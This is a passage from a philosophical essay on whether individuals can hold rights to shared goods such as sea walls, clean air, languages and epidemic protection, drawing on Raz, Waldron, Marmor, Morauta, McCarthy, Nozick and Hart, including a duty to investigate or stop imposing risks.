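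Her second objection is about membership. She compares holding a right jointly to several people lifting heavy furniture, where every person's effort is necessary. If every member's interest were necessary in the same way, a group of cyclists would lose its right to a cycle path when one of them moved away, and newcomers would not acquire it. But Raz's third condition requires only that no member's interest be sufficient, not that each be necessary. With 10,000 residents and a threshold of 6,250, more than 3,700 people could leave before the remaining residents' combined gains no longer covered the cost of the wall. Newcomers would add their interests to the total.

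James Griffin, a philosopher who wrote about group rights in 2008, is sceptical of them for another reason. According to Jones, Griffin takes supposed group rights case by case and argues that each is either not a right or a set of individual rights. If a group's right to the sea wall were a set of individual rights, each person's right would have to be a right to something less than the whole wall.

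Preda suggests that each person may have a more basic right, such as a right to a share of resources, which a public good can satisfy when enough other people have similar rights. In her example, someone's right to the means of a healthy life does not entitle him to a public bicycle scheme, but a city may have to set one up if the scheme would satisfy many such rights at once. Similarly, each resident might have a right to £500 worth of protection, and the city could satisfy 10,000 of these rights by building one wall. The basic right would come before the duty to build, which answers her own objection about priority.

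This proposal works best when the money comes from outside the town. If the town collects £500 from each resident to spend £500 on each, a right to a share of resources does not explain why anyone had to contribute.

### Can other people's interests add weight to one person's right?

Raz's definition seems to require the right-holder's own interest to carry the whole justification. But Raz himself describes rights that do not work this way. In one of his examples, journalists have a qualified right to protect their sources, based on their interest in being able to collect information. That interest merits so much protection only because the public benefits from what journalists find out. Cruft (2021) quotes the passage and concludes that the duties not to make journalists reveal their sources are ultimately for the good of the public.

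Raz developed the idea in *Rights and Individual Well-Being*, a chapter of his 1994 book *Ethics in the Public Domain*, and more briefly in *Rights and Politics*, a lecture from the same year. In the lecture, he says that a person has a right to something if having it would serve that person's interest and "the case for protecting and promoting that interest" justifies a duty on someone else. That case can include the good that protecting the interest does for others.

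The right to vote is one of his examples. Each voter has an interest in being able to vote, but everyone has an interest in living under a democratic government, including young children, who cannot vote. This common interest makes the right more stringent than the voter's interest alone might have made it. It also explains why nobody may sell a vote, since a trade in votes would undermine democracy even if the sellers were fully compensated for their loss.

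If other people's interests can count in this way, the resident's case for the wall includes the £7,999,200 it brings her neighbours as well as her own protection, and so easily exceeds £5 million. Every resident would then have an individual right to the wall. But so would a tourist who visited for an afternoon and gained a penny's worth of protection, because everyone else's gains would make up the difference. Even the slightest interest in a worthwhile public good would amount to a right to it, so the sufficiency test would exclude almost nothing.

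Raz's examples suggest a narrower reading. The public benefits because journalists can protect their sources, and would lose information if they could not. The resident's neighbours benefit from the wall that protects her, not from her safety itself, and they would lose nothing if a gap left only her house exposed. Their interests are therefore reasons to build the wall, but not reasons to protect her in particular. Raz is also describing rights to things that each person can have separately, such as a vote or property. Respecting these rights helps to maintain a public good, but they are not rights to that good.

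The narrower reading still strengthens some individual claims. Vaccinating one person against a contagious disease protects others because it protects her, so their interests can add weight to her right to the vaccine. The narrower reading does much less to support a right to clean air, and Raz leaves open whether such a right exists. He calls unpolluted air a common good because it serves the same interest of everyone without their having to compete for it, but he mentions a right to it only with the qualification "assuming you have one".

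Preda draws a different lesson from the example of the journalists. If the interests that justify a right need not be its holder's, a right that takes 10,000 people's interests to justify need not be held jointly by those 10,000 people. Each resident could have her own right to the benefit of the wall. Preda compares this to class actions, in which it may take several people's interests together to establish a breach of duty, although each person has an individual right. She thinks rights to clean air are also individual, even though a single person's interest is unlikely to ground one.

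If she is correct, we cannot tell what grounds a right by counting its holders. A court could let each resident sue over the missing wall while justifying the city's duty by everyone's combined interests. The residents would have individual rights to a shared good, but those rights would not show that one resident's interest was enough to justify the duty.

### Does such a right keep its force?

People usually invoke a right in order to settle a question without weighing costs and benefits again. Preda calls this its peremptory force and argues that rights based on interests lack it. If the residents have a right to the sea wall because its £8 million benefit exceeds its £5 million cost, they lose that right if the price of concrete pushes the cost to £9 million. A resident who told the city treasurer that she had a right to the wall would add nothing to his calculation of costs and benefits.

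Some followers of Raz answer that rights provide exclusionary reasons, meaning reasons not to act for certain other reasons. Preda gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for lunch. The promise excludes bad weather as a reason to stay at home, but it does not exclude another friend's crisis, so one may miss the lunch to help him. A severe migraine also seems a good enough excuse. Raz says that exclusionary reasons exclude other reasons by their kind and not by their weight, but the difference between bad weather and a migraine seems to be one of weight.

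Even if the idea works for promises, Preda doubts that it works for duties based on well-being. A promise binds because someone made it, whatever its content, so nobody has to weigh all the original reasons again. An interest has no such independent source of authority. When duties based on two people's interests conflict, Raz's followers usually resolve the conflict by asking which interest is weightier. Preda objects that the outcome then depends on the interests alone, and the rights make no difference. After a real conflict of rights, something should also still be owed to the person whose right was overridden, such as an apology or compensation.

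Zanghellini (2017), in *Raz on Rights*, defends Raz's theory by arguing that it allows rights to take precedence over competing considerations because of the kind of reason they provide, not only because they weigh more. On his reading, the duties that rights ground are peremptory reasons for action, and a right that grounds no duty is not a right. He infers that a state that writes a right into its constitution commits itself to at least a minimum of duties not to violate it, namely those most closely connected with the interest the right protects.

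A guaranteed minimum is easier to identify for some rights than for others. A constitutional right to physical security would at least forbid the city from demolishing an existing sea wall without good reason. It is much less clear that the minimum includes a new wall, and its cost has to be weighed.

Preda's own argument suggests a partial remedy, since she does not object to treating valid legal rules as exclusionary reasons. If the city council passes a law requiring the wall, the treasurer can no longer refuse to build it just because he would rather spend the money on roads. The residents would then have a right with some peremptory force, but that force would come from the council's decision. Before the council decided, they could argue only that their interests were strong enough to require such a law.

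### Comparing burdens person by person

Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon can avoid adding up interests. They hold that a principle is justified if no individual could reasonably reject it, and they compare individuals' objections one at a time. In the case of the wall, a resident left without one loses protection worth £800, while a person who has to pay for it loses at most £500. The resident's objection to having no wall is therefore stronger than anyone's objection to paying, even that of someone who lives on a hill and gains nothing from the wall.

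One difficulty is that the comparison ignores how many people are on each side. If the other 9,999 residents have put their houses on stilts, the remaining resident still stands to lose £800 and nobody else has to pay more than £500, so the city should apparently spend £5 million on her. If the city spread that cost over five million taxpayers at £1 each, an interest worth £2 would be enough to justify it. The opposite problem arises in *Group rights and shared interests*, where Preda, citing later work by Raz on numbers, considers a choice between saving one person's life and saving many others from paralysis. The person facing death has the strongest individual claim no matter how many others face paralysis, yet it is not implausible that we should save the many.

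A contractualist can answer the first difficulty by comparing general principles instead of single payments. One such principle might let any resident demand £800 worth of protection whenever this costs nobody more than £500. If all 10,000 residents used it to demand separate projects, each would pay £5 million in total and gain £800, so anyone could reasonably reject the principle. The wall is different because one payment of £500 from each resident meets all 10,000 claims.

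The number of beneficiaries then matters even though nobody adds their gains together. Suppose that every resident benefits from exactly one project and pays £500 towards each. If each project serves 5,000 people, the town needs two, and each resident pays £1,000 for a gain of £800. Residents come out ahead only if each project serves more than 6,250 people on average, which is also the number above which the combined gains from the wall exceed its cost. The agreement depends on everyone benefiting at some point, so it fails for the person on the hill, who pays for every project and never gains.

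Assessing principles rather than single acts also changes the answer about whether one resident may refuse to pay. If benefits rise evenly with money, a neighbour who refuses keeps £500 and deprives each other resident of protection worth only 8p, so nobody has a strong objection to his refusal alone. But under a principle permitting everyone to refuse, each resident would save £500 and lose protection worth £800, so each has reason to reject it on her own behalf. This supports a duty to join a scheme in which others also pay, but leaves open what a person owes when others do not.

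On this approach, a resident can say that the city owes her the wall, since her own objection is enough to defeat a principle that would leave the town without one. Raz could reply that her interest is still not sufficient by itself, because the price of meeting her claim is reasonable only while thousands of her neighbours need the same wall. The contractualist can grant this but deny that it matters, since the neighbours' needs make her claim affordable but do not justify it. The two sides agree about when the city must build the wall, but disagree about whether her neighbours' interests are part of the reason for the duty or only a condition of it.

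## Does it matter what kind of shared good is claimed?

The obstacle to an individual right to the sea wall was its price. Some philosophers think that individuals cannot have rights to certain shared goods even if those goods cost almost nothing. They give examples such as a living culture or a convivial party, which exist only among people who enjoy them together. If that is correct, we need to know whether the same is true of clean air or protection from epidemics.

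### Goods that people enjoy together

Waldron (1987) wrote *Can communal goods be human rights?* in response to a new generation of claimed human rights. The first generation covered civil liberties and the second covered economic and social rights. The new one included rights to peace, a clean environment and economic development. The United Nations General Assembly recognised a right to peace in 1984 and a right to development in 1986.

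In a passage that Marmor quotes, Waldron argues that no individual can have a right to a communal good. His reason is that the sufficiency test concerns one individual's interest "considered on its own", whereas a communal good has worth to the members of a group considered together, "and not as individual recipients of benefit". One of his examples is the conviviality of a party. A guest cannot take her portion of it home, and there would be none if she were the only one having a good time.

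Réaume calls these goods participatory. According to Peter Jones's entry on group rights in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people produce and enjoy them in the same activity, and that if there is a right to have such a good exist, a group must hold it. She allows that individuals normally have a right to join in and a right that others not stop them. For example, a violinist may have a right to play in an orchestra, but the right to play as an orchestra belongs to the group.

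Clean air, by contrast, benefits each person separately. Everybody in a town breathes the same air, but it is just as good for one resident's lungs when the neighbours are away. Réaume therefore accepts that individuals can have rights to clean air, even though nobody can supply it to one house at a time.

Leslie Green defines such goods in much the same way but calls them "shared", while Waldron calls them "communal" and Marmor "common". In *Two Views of Collective Rights*, Green (1991) distinguishes the rights of collective agents from rights to collective goods. He argues that only rights to collective goods can serve the political purposes people usually expect collective rights to serve, and that even they can do so only partly. Like Réaume, he thinks what people claim matters more than whether they are organised to claim it.

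Some goods are participatory only in part. Raz (1995), in the published text of *Rights and Politics*, groups a common language with unpolluted air rather than with parties and dances. Réaume treats language as at least partly participatory. Both descriptions fit. An immigrant who reads the road signs benefits from a common language much as she benefits from clean air, and she need not care whether anyone else enjoys it. But if she wants to joke with her family in the language she grew up with, they have to join in.

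### Does a guest have an interest of her own?

Marmor agrees with Waldron that nobody can enjoy a culture alone, but argues that a culture can still be good for each person individually. He thinks Waldron confuses the thing that has a property with the people who benefit from it. For example, conviviality is a property of a party, but it benefits the guests. Jones similarly argues that even when a good is necessarily collective, the interests that justify a group's right to it are those of the group's individual members.

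The last two speakers of a dying language illustrate Marmor's point. When one dies, the survivor loses something, and we can assess her loss without adding anyone else's to it. Her interest was entirely her own, even though she needed another speaker to satisfy it. It may still be too weak to place anyone under a duty. But that objection concerns the interest's weight, like the objection to a right to the sea wall, and does not depend on the good being participatory.

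### Duties to take part

Marmor also objects on moral grounds to individual rights to participatory goods. People can enjoy a culture only in the company of others who share the values that make it worth having. A duty to provide someone with that culture would therefore typically require other people to share those values, which Marmor thinks is incompatible with personal autonomy. A liberal society may require people to do valuable things, such as paying for schools, whether or not they see the point of them. But it should let people choose their own values, because those values are a large part of who they are.

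According to Marmor, Réaume goes further and says such duties are impossible, because nobody can compel another person to take a genuine interest in the arts. Marmor replies that parents may have a duty to love their children even though no one could enforce it. He grants that friendship probably loses its value if people offer it only out of duty, but he thinks culture is less vulnerable to this, since schools pass on much of it to reluctant pupils.

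This reply weakens Marmor's own objection. If a culture can survive some reluctant participants, a duty to take part in it need not be a duty to value it. Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, gives a clearer example. Stephen plays the trumpet in a jazz trio. He is exhausted, would have to borrow an instrument, and would stay at home if he had no obligations to the other players and the record label. He goes, and the trio improvises as well as it always does. Their improvisation is a participatory good, and Stephen took part only because he had a duty to. Morauta thinks that in suitable circumstances another member could have a right that he play.

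Marmor could answer that Stephen chose to join the trio. Marmor accepts that a golf club may require its members to share the values that make the game possible, provided that they joined freely and can leave without losing much. People do not choose their nation or first language. But Morauta also mentions children's weekly phone calls to their grandparents. Children do not choose their families, yet a grandmother may enjoy the call even if the child rang only because he had to.

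So Marmor's objection applies only to goods that lose their value when people take part without caring about them. Morauta nevertheless agrees that nobody is likely to have a right that others speak her native language with her, because her interest is probably too weak to justify such a duty, even when combined with other people's interests. He thinks this would be true whether or not the others had to value the language. He sees no reason to expect the same result for every participatory good, because the strength of the interests and the burden of the duties vary so much.

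Morauta distinguishes an "actualization right", which is a right that others actually take part, from a "conditional right", which is a right to take part if enough others choose to. The right to marry is conditional, since it doesn't oblige anyone to accept a proposal. Morauta treats both kinds as counterexamples to Réaume's view, but conditional rights look very similar to the individual rights to join in that she already accepts. Conditional rights are also of little use to someone who wants a good provided, because everyone else remains free to stay away.

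Actualization rights are counterexamples, but they do not show that one person's interest is enough to ground a duty, because Morauta allows other people's interests to be part of the justification. For example, a parent who cares for a severely disabled child may have a right to financial support from the government, even if the parent's interest would not be enough to justify it without the child's.

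In *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, Goemans (2018) sides with Réaume on actions that are necessary for producing a participatory good, which he calls threshold actions, and with Morauta on the rest, which are surplus. He concludes that groups as well as individuals should hold rights to participatory goods, and he would give groups legal standing to sue on behalf of minority languages whose speakers live among a majority. One more conversation in a language with a million speakers is presumably surplus, so an individual right to that conversation would be easier to defend than a right to the language's survival.

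### Equal standing

The logic of rights may allow one speaker to have a right to everyone else's participation, but the idea still seems very objectionable. Jones thinks a moral assumption about equality explains why. Suppose that only one member of a nation had a right that the nation govern itself. His compatriots would then live in a self-governing nation only because he was entitled to it. He would have a right over their lives that they did not have themselves. Jones suggests that we take the wrongness of this for granted, and so readily accept that only groups can have rights to participatory goods. He says the same about rights to public goods as public goods.

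This explains what is wrong with a right that only one person has. It does not show that the right must belong to the group, because giving each member the same individual right would also satisfy equality. For a language, that remedy would be worse than the problem, because speakers who could all require each other's conversation would have equal standing but very little freedom. The remaining objection would be the burden of the duties, which is also what persuaded Morauta.

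Equal individual rights to clean air are much less troubling. They limit what people may burn and may require them to pay for cleaner heating, but they don't require anyone to join in another person's way of life. Even unequal rights seem tolerable here. If a town had to clean its air because one severely asthmatic resident needed it, her neighbours would have cleaner air because of her right, but she would not be deciding what sort of community they lived in. Jones accepts that people of equal standing can have unequal interests in a good, but he thinks it very unlikely, in a group of any size, that one person's interest would be so exceptional that she alone had a right to have the good provided for everybody.

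### Rights to a share and rights to the conditions

Marmor thinks people can still have some rights over participatory goods, because once such a good exists, its distribution can be unfair. People may have a right not to be shut out of their community's solidarity, because exclusion humiliates them and marks them as inferior. They may also have a right to a fair share of its cultural resources. Marmor compares this to friendship, where people can make demands on their existing friends but cannot demand that a stranger become one. Similarly, he doubts that anyone has a right to political power as such, but he thinks individuals may have a right to an equal share of it, and that the right to democracy is a right of this kind.

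A right to a share of a good is most useful when the good is certain to exist. Somebody will always have political power in a state, so a claim to an equal share of it has practical consequences. Epidemic protection, by contrast, may not exist at all. If a city vaccinates every district but one, the people left out can complain of unfairness without showing that the city had a duty to start vaccinating. But the city could end the unfairness by cancelling the programme for everyone, so a duty to provide the protection in the first place needs a different ground.

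Marmor's other positive claim is more helpful on provision. He assumes for the sake of argument that an ethnic minority can have a right to its culture against the majority, and asks what this is a right to. In his view, Aboriginal communities are asking the state for a share of material resources so that their culture can compete with the majority's. They are not asking for the culture itself, which the state could not give them. Réaume's group rights are also held against outsiders, who may have to refrain from interfering and perhaps to supply resources, but need not join in.

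Marmor's right to material conditions does not extend to Yiddish culture. He believed in 2001 that no distinct minority in any liberal country still practised that culture, as opposed to merely speaking the language. A right to Yiddish would therefore have to be a right to the culture itself, and he concludes that nobody has such a right. He also denies that members of a minority owe it to the group to keep its culture alive, although the group may spend its resources on schools or recreation that encourage them to do so.

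Classrooms, textbooks and radio transmitters support a participatory good but are not participatory goods themselves. A taxpayer who dislikes the language and the radio programmes can still pay for them, and the speakers will benefit just as much. Marmor's objection therefore doesn't apply to the duty to supply them. Whether anyone has a right to them depends, as with the sea wall, on how strong the interests are and how burdensome the duty is.

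### Protection from epidemics

On Morauta's definition, a participatory good consists in a joint activity, so staying free of measles is not participatory even when a joint activity produces it. An infection stops spreading when enough people are immune, so one person may stay healthy only because her neighbours do. But their health is a cause of hers, not a part of it, and she would have the same protection if she could isolate herself completely. At a party, by contrast, the other guests' enjoyment is part of what each guest enjoys.

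People also do not have to share her values. Someone who gets vaccinated to get an afternoon off work protects her just as much as someone who does it out of concern for public health. Marmor's objection to duties to value therefore does not apply, and neither does Réaume's claim that participation must be willing. Compulsory vaccination and quarantine still raise a different concern about autonomy, because they interfere with people's bodies and movements. That concern counts against particular ways of providing protection, but much less against a tax that pays for laboratories and disease monitoring.

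The objections that depend on people enjoying a good together therefore don't apply to clean air, epidemic protection or coastal defences. They apply to living languages, religious communities and other cultural goods, but only to the parts that require participation. Cost is still an obstacle for both kinds of good. A person's interest in a protective good can also conflict with their other interests. Raz imagines owning shares worth millions in the companies that pollute the air most. He would still have an interest in breathing clean air, but on balance he might be better off if the pollution continued.

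Raz's 1984 examples of collective goods (in his sense) were mostly cultural: a tolerant society, an educated one, a cultured one. A beautiful town is an exception, since a person can admire it alone. Raz denied that individuals have rights to these goods because maintaining them constrains most of the population. This reason is persuasive for a cultured society, because one person's right to it seems to give her a say in how others spend their free time. Readers may agree that she has no such right because they don't want anyone to have that power, rather than because they have weighed her interest against the burden on others.

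That agreement does not extend to protective goods. Someone who applies Raz's denial to flood defences or disease monitoring has to show, for each good, that one person's interest in it is too slight to justify the burden of providing it.

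## Can the duty follow from a right not to be put at risk?

So far, every argument for an individual right to a shared good has started from somebody's interest in having the good. One can also start from what other people are doing to her. A woman who lives downstream of a chemical factory may have no right that anyone supply research on river pollution, but she may well have a right that the factory not poison her. If its managers cannot respect that right without doing some research, a negative right has led to a duty to find something out. The argument has four steps:

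1. People have a claim that others not expose them to serious risk without justification.
2. So anyone who imposes a risk on others must take reasonable precautions.
3. Nobody can choose reasonable precautions without knowing roughly how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what would reduce it.
4. So whoever imposes the risk must obtain that knowledge or stop.

The duty is conditional. The managers can meet it either by studying the chemical or by no longer releasing it.

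### Risks that harm nobody

Suppose A loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B's head while B sleeps, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and B never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that A still seems to have infringed a right of B's. No amount of pleasure could justify the act, a bystander could have used force to prevent it, and the state could punish A for it.

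The simplest explanation is that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. McCarthy (1997) defends this claim, which he calls the Risk Thesis, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a certain one-unit harm.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek explains the wrong of imposing a risk as a loss of autonomy. A trap hidden across a path removes that path from a walker's safe options, even if she goes another way, and he argues that a risk narrows a person's options similarly. But if autonomy requires only an adequate range of options, as Raz holds, someone with plenty of other safe paths loses little autonomy when one becomes dangerous. Rowe, in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, criticises Oberdiek and two other writers for treating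 a risk as a harm even when it leads to no injury or fear. Smith thinks that treating risks as harms would only require philosophers to restate their puzzles about which risks are permissible.

Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected the Risk Thesis. McCarthy reports that Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, counted it against a theory of rights if the theory treated morally insignificant acts, such as driving past someone, as infringements. If she is right, careless managers may still act wrongly, but their duty to investigate would need a different basis, such as the villagers' right not to be harmed.

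### Why the right need not forbid ordinary life

Anyone who makes toast creates a tiny chance of a fire that kills a neighbour. If every risk infringes a right, and nobody may ever infringe a right, then nobody may make toast, drive a car or light a gas stove. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

One reply limits the right to high risks. McCarthy objects with a case in which a man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk. If the right covered only risks above a threshold between those two figures, only dumping the chemical in the pond would infringe anyone's right, even though pouring it into the river would cause 100,000 times as many deaths on average.

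The threshold is also hard to set. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of libertarianism, acknowledges that this is a serious problem for theories of natural rights. On such theories, stealing even a penny violates a right, so there is no minimum size for harms that are certain and no principled way to set one for risks.

McCarthy prefers to say that people may sometimes infringe rights. Suppose someone needs a little of a drug to save his life, and its owner, who has plenty, is away on holiday. He may take what he needs, but he infringes her right and must compensate her later. McCarthy adopts Thomson's idea that the good an infringement does must sufficiently outweigh the burden on the right-holder. The risk from making toast is so slight that a small pleasure can justify it, but in normal circumstances nothing would justify exposing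 someone to high levels of radiation.

Smith replies that a right is worth very little if somebody's wish for toast can override it. He also doubts that McCarthy can distinguish making toast from a form of Russian roulette in which the player picks a revolver at random from a huge number, only one of which is loaded. The risk to B could be as small as the risk from a toaster, but the game would still be wrong. McCarthy suggests that the player intends to impose a risk, while someone making toast only foresees one. Smith then imagines a man with a broken toaster who plays the game because a stranger has promised him toast for doing so. This man wants only the toast, but his act is hardly better than the original player's.

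Smith concludes that the right concerns how abnormal the harm would be, not only how probable it is. If A shot B, nobody would need a special explanation, however many revolvers there were, whereas if A's toast killed B, people would ask about faulty wiring or a gas leak. This account seems right about both cases but is hard to apply to an untested chemical. If the chemical is toxic, illness downstream needs no special explanation, but the managers do not know whether it is toxic.

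Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, one that other considerations can override. In his view, exposure is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic could pass this test, since a pedestrian endangered by buses and ambulances also benefits from them. A factory that puts a village at risk and sends all the benefits elsewhere would fail it, even if the factory did more good than harm overall. This criterion also gives the villagers a reason to demand research, because nobody can tell whether a system works to their advantage without knowing how it affects them.

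In a related proposal, Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death in pursuit of their own goals. Nozick objects that a child killed by one of these risks never gets a comparable benefit from imposing risks on others. Hansson could answer that the system also benefits children by bringing them food and doctors, but how much a child benefits depends on the system and on how long the child lives.

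Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, finds serious practical problems with thresholds and with treating every risk as an infringement that requires compensation. He concludes that paralysis seems to defeat a right against risk unless someone supplies an adequate threshold. His objection is less damaging to the four-step argument, which concerns only serious and unjustified risks. We can be confident that releasing tonnes of an untested chemical into a village's drinking water needs a justification, even if we cannot say exactly where the threshold lies.

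### Investigate or stop

Nozick came close to the argument's conclusion while discussing private punishment. He imagines a society without a state, in which people may punish criminals themselves, and a punisher who determines guilt by reading tea leaves. If the victim happens to be guilty, the punisher has not violated the victim's rights. Nozick still thinks the punisher acted wrongly, because he was in no position to know. He proposes the general principle that if someone knows an act would violate another person's rights unless a certain condition held, he may not perform the act until he has ascertained, from the best feasible position, that the condition holds (pp. 106–107).

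For the factory, the condition has to be that the risk from the chemical is within acceptable limits. Requiring that the chemical will harm nobody would bring back paralysis, since a driver can never ascertain that he will harm nobody. The duty to investigate needs limits too, or people would have to study the risks of even everyday acts. McCarthy's sliding scale suggests a sensible rule: how much people must find out depends on how bad the harm might be, how many people it might affect and how much the investigation would cost. Under this rule, a company that makes toasters should test them for fire risk, but someone making breakfast need not.

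It is less clear whether the managers owe this investigation to the villagers. Nozick tentatively suggests that requirements like his come from moral considerations about the person who acts, rather than from a right of the person acted upon. On that view, managers who release an untested chemical that turns out to be harmless have acted wrongly but wronged nobody. The villagers' right not to be poisoned would explain why the managers had to check, but the duty to check would not be a directed duty.

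If risk depends on the available evidence, the managers put each villager at risk when they release the chemical without knowing its effects, whatever later research shows. Under the Risk Thesis, each villager could then complain that the managers had imposed this risk on her without adequate justification.

### Why a libertarian can accept the duty

Libertarians generally deny that anyone may force a person to supply goods to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes a later book in which Nozick says that society may coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights.

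A duty to investigate or stop is consistent with this. A neighbour who releases nothing into the river does not have to help fund a study, and the managers have to pay for one only if they want to keep exposing other people to the chemical. Henry Shue distinguishes duties to avoid depriving people, to protect them and to aid them. The duty to investigate or stop is of the first kind.

The managers might reply that stopping would cost them money, so the villagers should compensate them. Nozick thinks people sometimes owe compensation when they forbid an act that only might cause harm. For example, people with epilepsy who are forbidden to drive are at a disadvantage in a society that depends on cars, and those whom the ban makes safer should compensate them. But he denies that residents owe anything to a manufacturer whom they prevent from using a dangerous, highly efficient process, because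 he doesn't think losing one's most profitable option is the kind of disadvantage that requires compensation. *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (Rabinowitz 1978) argues that Nozick's account of when people may forcibly prevent risky acts is radically mistaken. A libertarian who agreed could still accept the duty to investigate or stop, since it does not depend on Nozick's rules about compensation.

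Managers who offer to pay damages instead of funding research do not remove the need for that research. Besides prohibiting a risky act, Nozick considers allowing it if the agent compensates everyone it actually harms, or everyone it exposes to the risk. McCarthy's dissertation, *Morality and Risk*, describes an important form of compensation that the exposed person receives if and only if she is harmed. But before the factory can compensate a villager for an illness, someone has to determine whether the chemical caused it. To pay everyone for the risk, the managers need to know how large it is. Compensation also comes too late to benefit a villager if the chemical kills her.

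Expense is also less of a problem for this argument than for the argument for a right to a sea wall. However expensive the research is, the managers can always stop instead, so the duty never requires them to give up more than they would lose by stopping. If the chemical might well kill the one family that drinks from the river, the family's interest is enough to require the factory to investigate or stop.

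The difficulty about numbers arises again when the factory exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each. The risk to any one person would probably not justify closing a valuable factory. McCarthy thinks that each of the million has a right and that these rights add up to a stronger constraint, although he concedes that philosophers lack a clear theory of how rights add up. On Raz's account, there would be no individual rights to add up, so the duty would need a collective right or a collective ground.

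### Five factories and one study

Many risks come from several sources. Suppose five factories release the same poorly understood chemical into a river. Each earns £600,000 more with it than it would with a safe substitute. A £1 million study would determine whether the chemical is dangerous in the amounts they release, and there is a one-in-four chance that it is. If it is, all five must switch to the substitute. Before research costs, the study therefore has an expected value to each factory of three-quarters of £600,000, or £450,000.

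| What the factories do | Expected gain to each factory |
|---|---|
| All switch to the substitute | £0 |
| Each pays for its own study | −£550,000 |
| One pays and publishes the results | −£550,000 for the payer, £450,000 for each of the others |
| All five share the cost | £250,000 |

Only sharing the cost leaves every factory better off than switching would. But all four arrangements respect the villagers' right equally well, as long as nobody releases the chemical before the study is finished or after it finds danger. The villagers can insist that each factory know whether the chemical is dangerous or stop releasing it, but not that the factories save money by working together or keep using the chemical.

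The villagers also cannot complain about a factory that waits for another to publish a study and then relies on the results, because that factory has the knowledge it needs. If it owes money for the research, it owes it to whoever paid, and that debt is more likely to rest on fairness than on the villagers' right not to be put at risk.

The right does change who needs the study. If the factories could release the chemical without investigating it, each would earn £600,000 and gain nothing from research. If they have to investigate or stop, the study is worth £450,000 to each factory and £2.25 million to all five. Since it costs £1 million, they face the same free-riding problem as with the flood wall.

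A government could deal with this by charging every factory £200,000 for a shared study. If the villagers' right were the only justification for the charge, the government would have to exempt a factory that offered an adequate study of its own. The government could have good reasons to refuse, such as avoiding five identical studies or preventing free-riding, but those reasons do not come from anyone's right not to be put at risk.

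The duty can still extend beyond a factory's own product. If scientists cannot assess the chemical without a new laboratory test, a factory that wants to use it must help develop the test, wait for someone else to develop it, or do without the chemical. But a factory that already understands its own releases has no duty on this basis to study another factory's chemicals. The same limit would apply to AI developers if they impose risks on the public.

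### When risks add up or have already been imposed

A private study is not always enough. Suppose the river can safely absorb 40 kg of the chemical a day and each of the five factories releases 10 kg. No factory's release is dangerous by itself, but together the five releases exceed the limit by 10 kg. A manager who wants to know whether her factory's release is safe also has to know how much the other four release.

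Nozick discusses a similar problem, in which each act carries too little risk of harm to frighten anyone, but many such acts together frighten everyone. He thinks banning them all would be unnecessarily strict. Yet deciding which to permit, or taxing each one, requires a central authority, which a stateless society lacks. Similarly, the villagers' right rules out a total of 50 kg but does not determine whether one factory should stop or all five should cut back to 8 kg. The factories have to agree on limits, accept limits set by somebody else or stop. If they continue, they have a duty to cooperate, which will often involve sharing the cost of monitoring the river.

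Past releases support a stronger duty. Suppose the factories have released the chemical for ten years and it has accumulated in the village's wells. Even if the factories stop today, the villagers will still be exposed tomorrow and need to know whether to drink the water or see a doctor. If the factories exposed them without justification, finding this out is part of repairing the wrong, and the factories can no longer avoid the duty by stopping. A libertarian can accept this because the duty arises from an earlier infringement of the villagers' rights. The case is weaker if nobody could reasonably have suspected the chemical at the time. McCarthy admits that intuitions about compensation are often unclear when people infringe rights without full information.

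Here the villagers are owed the study itself, and all five factories helped create the need for it. But if one factory pays for the whole study, the villagers get the information they were owed, and only that factory can complain that the other four did not pay.

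## What could ground the duty if no individual right does?

Suppose four of the five factories agree to split the £1 million study and pay £250,000 each, while the fifth waits and uses their results. The four that paid have a complaint against the fifth, although the villagers do not. If the fifth had joined, the other four would have paid only £200,000 each, so its refusal cost each of them £50,000.

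This complaint is about fairness, and it does not depend on anyone having had a right to the study. Philosophers have also tried to ground duties to provide shared goods in beneficence and in a duty to support just institutions. These grounds are more promising than Raz's intrinsic duties, such as the duty not to burn a Van Gogh, which are too undemanding to explain why anyone must pay for a flood wall.

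### Fairness among contributors

H. L. A. Hart stated the principle of fairness in his 1955 essay *Are There Any Natural Rights?* He thought that when people conduct a joint enterprise according to rules that restrict their liberty, those who have accepted the restrictions have "a right to a similar submission" from those who have benefited. John Rawls adopted the principle in 1964 and called the resulting duty one of fair play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), the enterprise must be reasonably just and mutually beneficial. Shirking is then wrong even if it does not threaten the enterprise.

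If the city bills more people for the sea wall than it needs to, no single payment is necessary, but fairness can still explain why each person has to pay. Someone who keeps his £500 gets the same protection as his neighbours and leaves the cost to them, whether or not the wall would stand without his money.

He wrongs the other contributors. Their right against him is to his contribution, not to the wall. Someone who benefits from the wall without being asked to pay, such as a tourist, has no such complaint against him.

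Hart gives this right to people who have already accepted restrictions, so nobody has it until a scheme exists. If every household in a town refuses to pay for a wall, none has taken advantage of the others, even if refusing was foolish. The principle also gives little support to a factory that pays for the whole study alone, without any agreement, since one company's purchase is hardly a joint enterprise. That factory would do better to appeal to a broader principle of reciprocity. Lawrence Becker, quoted in Klosko's *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* (2020), holds that people ought to return good in proportion to the good they receive.

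According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Hart based fairness on an individual right, the equal right to be free. When some people give up part of their freedom to produce goods that everyone can enjoy, requiring the same of the other beneficiaries makes their freedom equal again. If Hart is correct, this right grounds the duty to pay for a flood wall. But people who build no wall at all do not infringe it.

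### Benefits that nobody asked for

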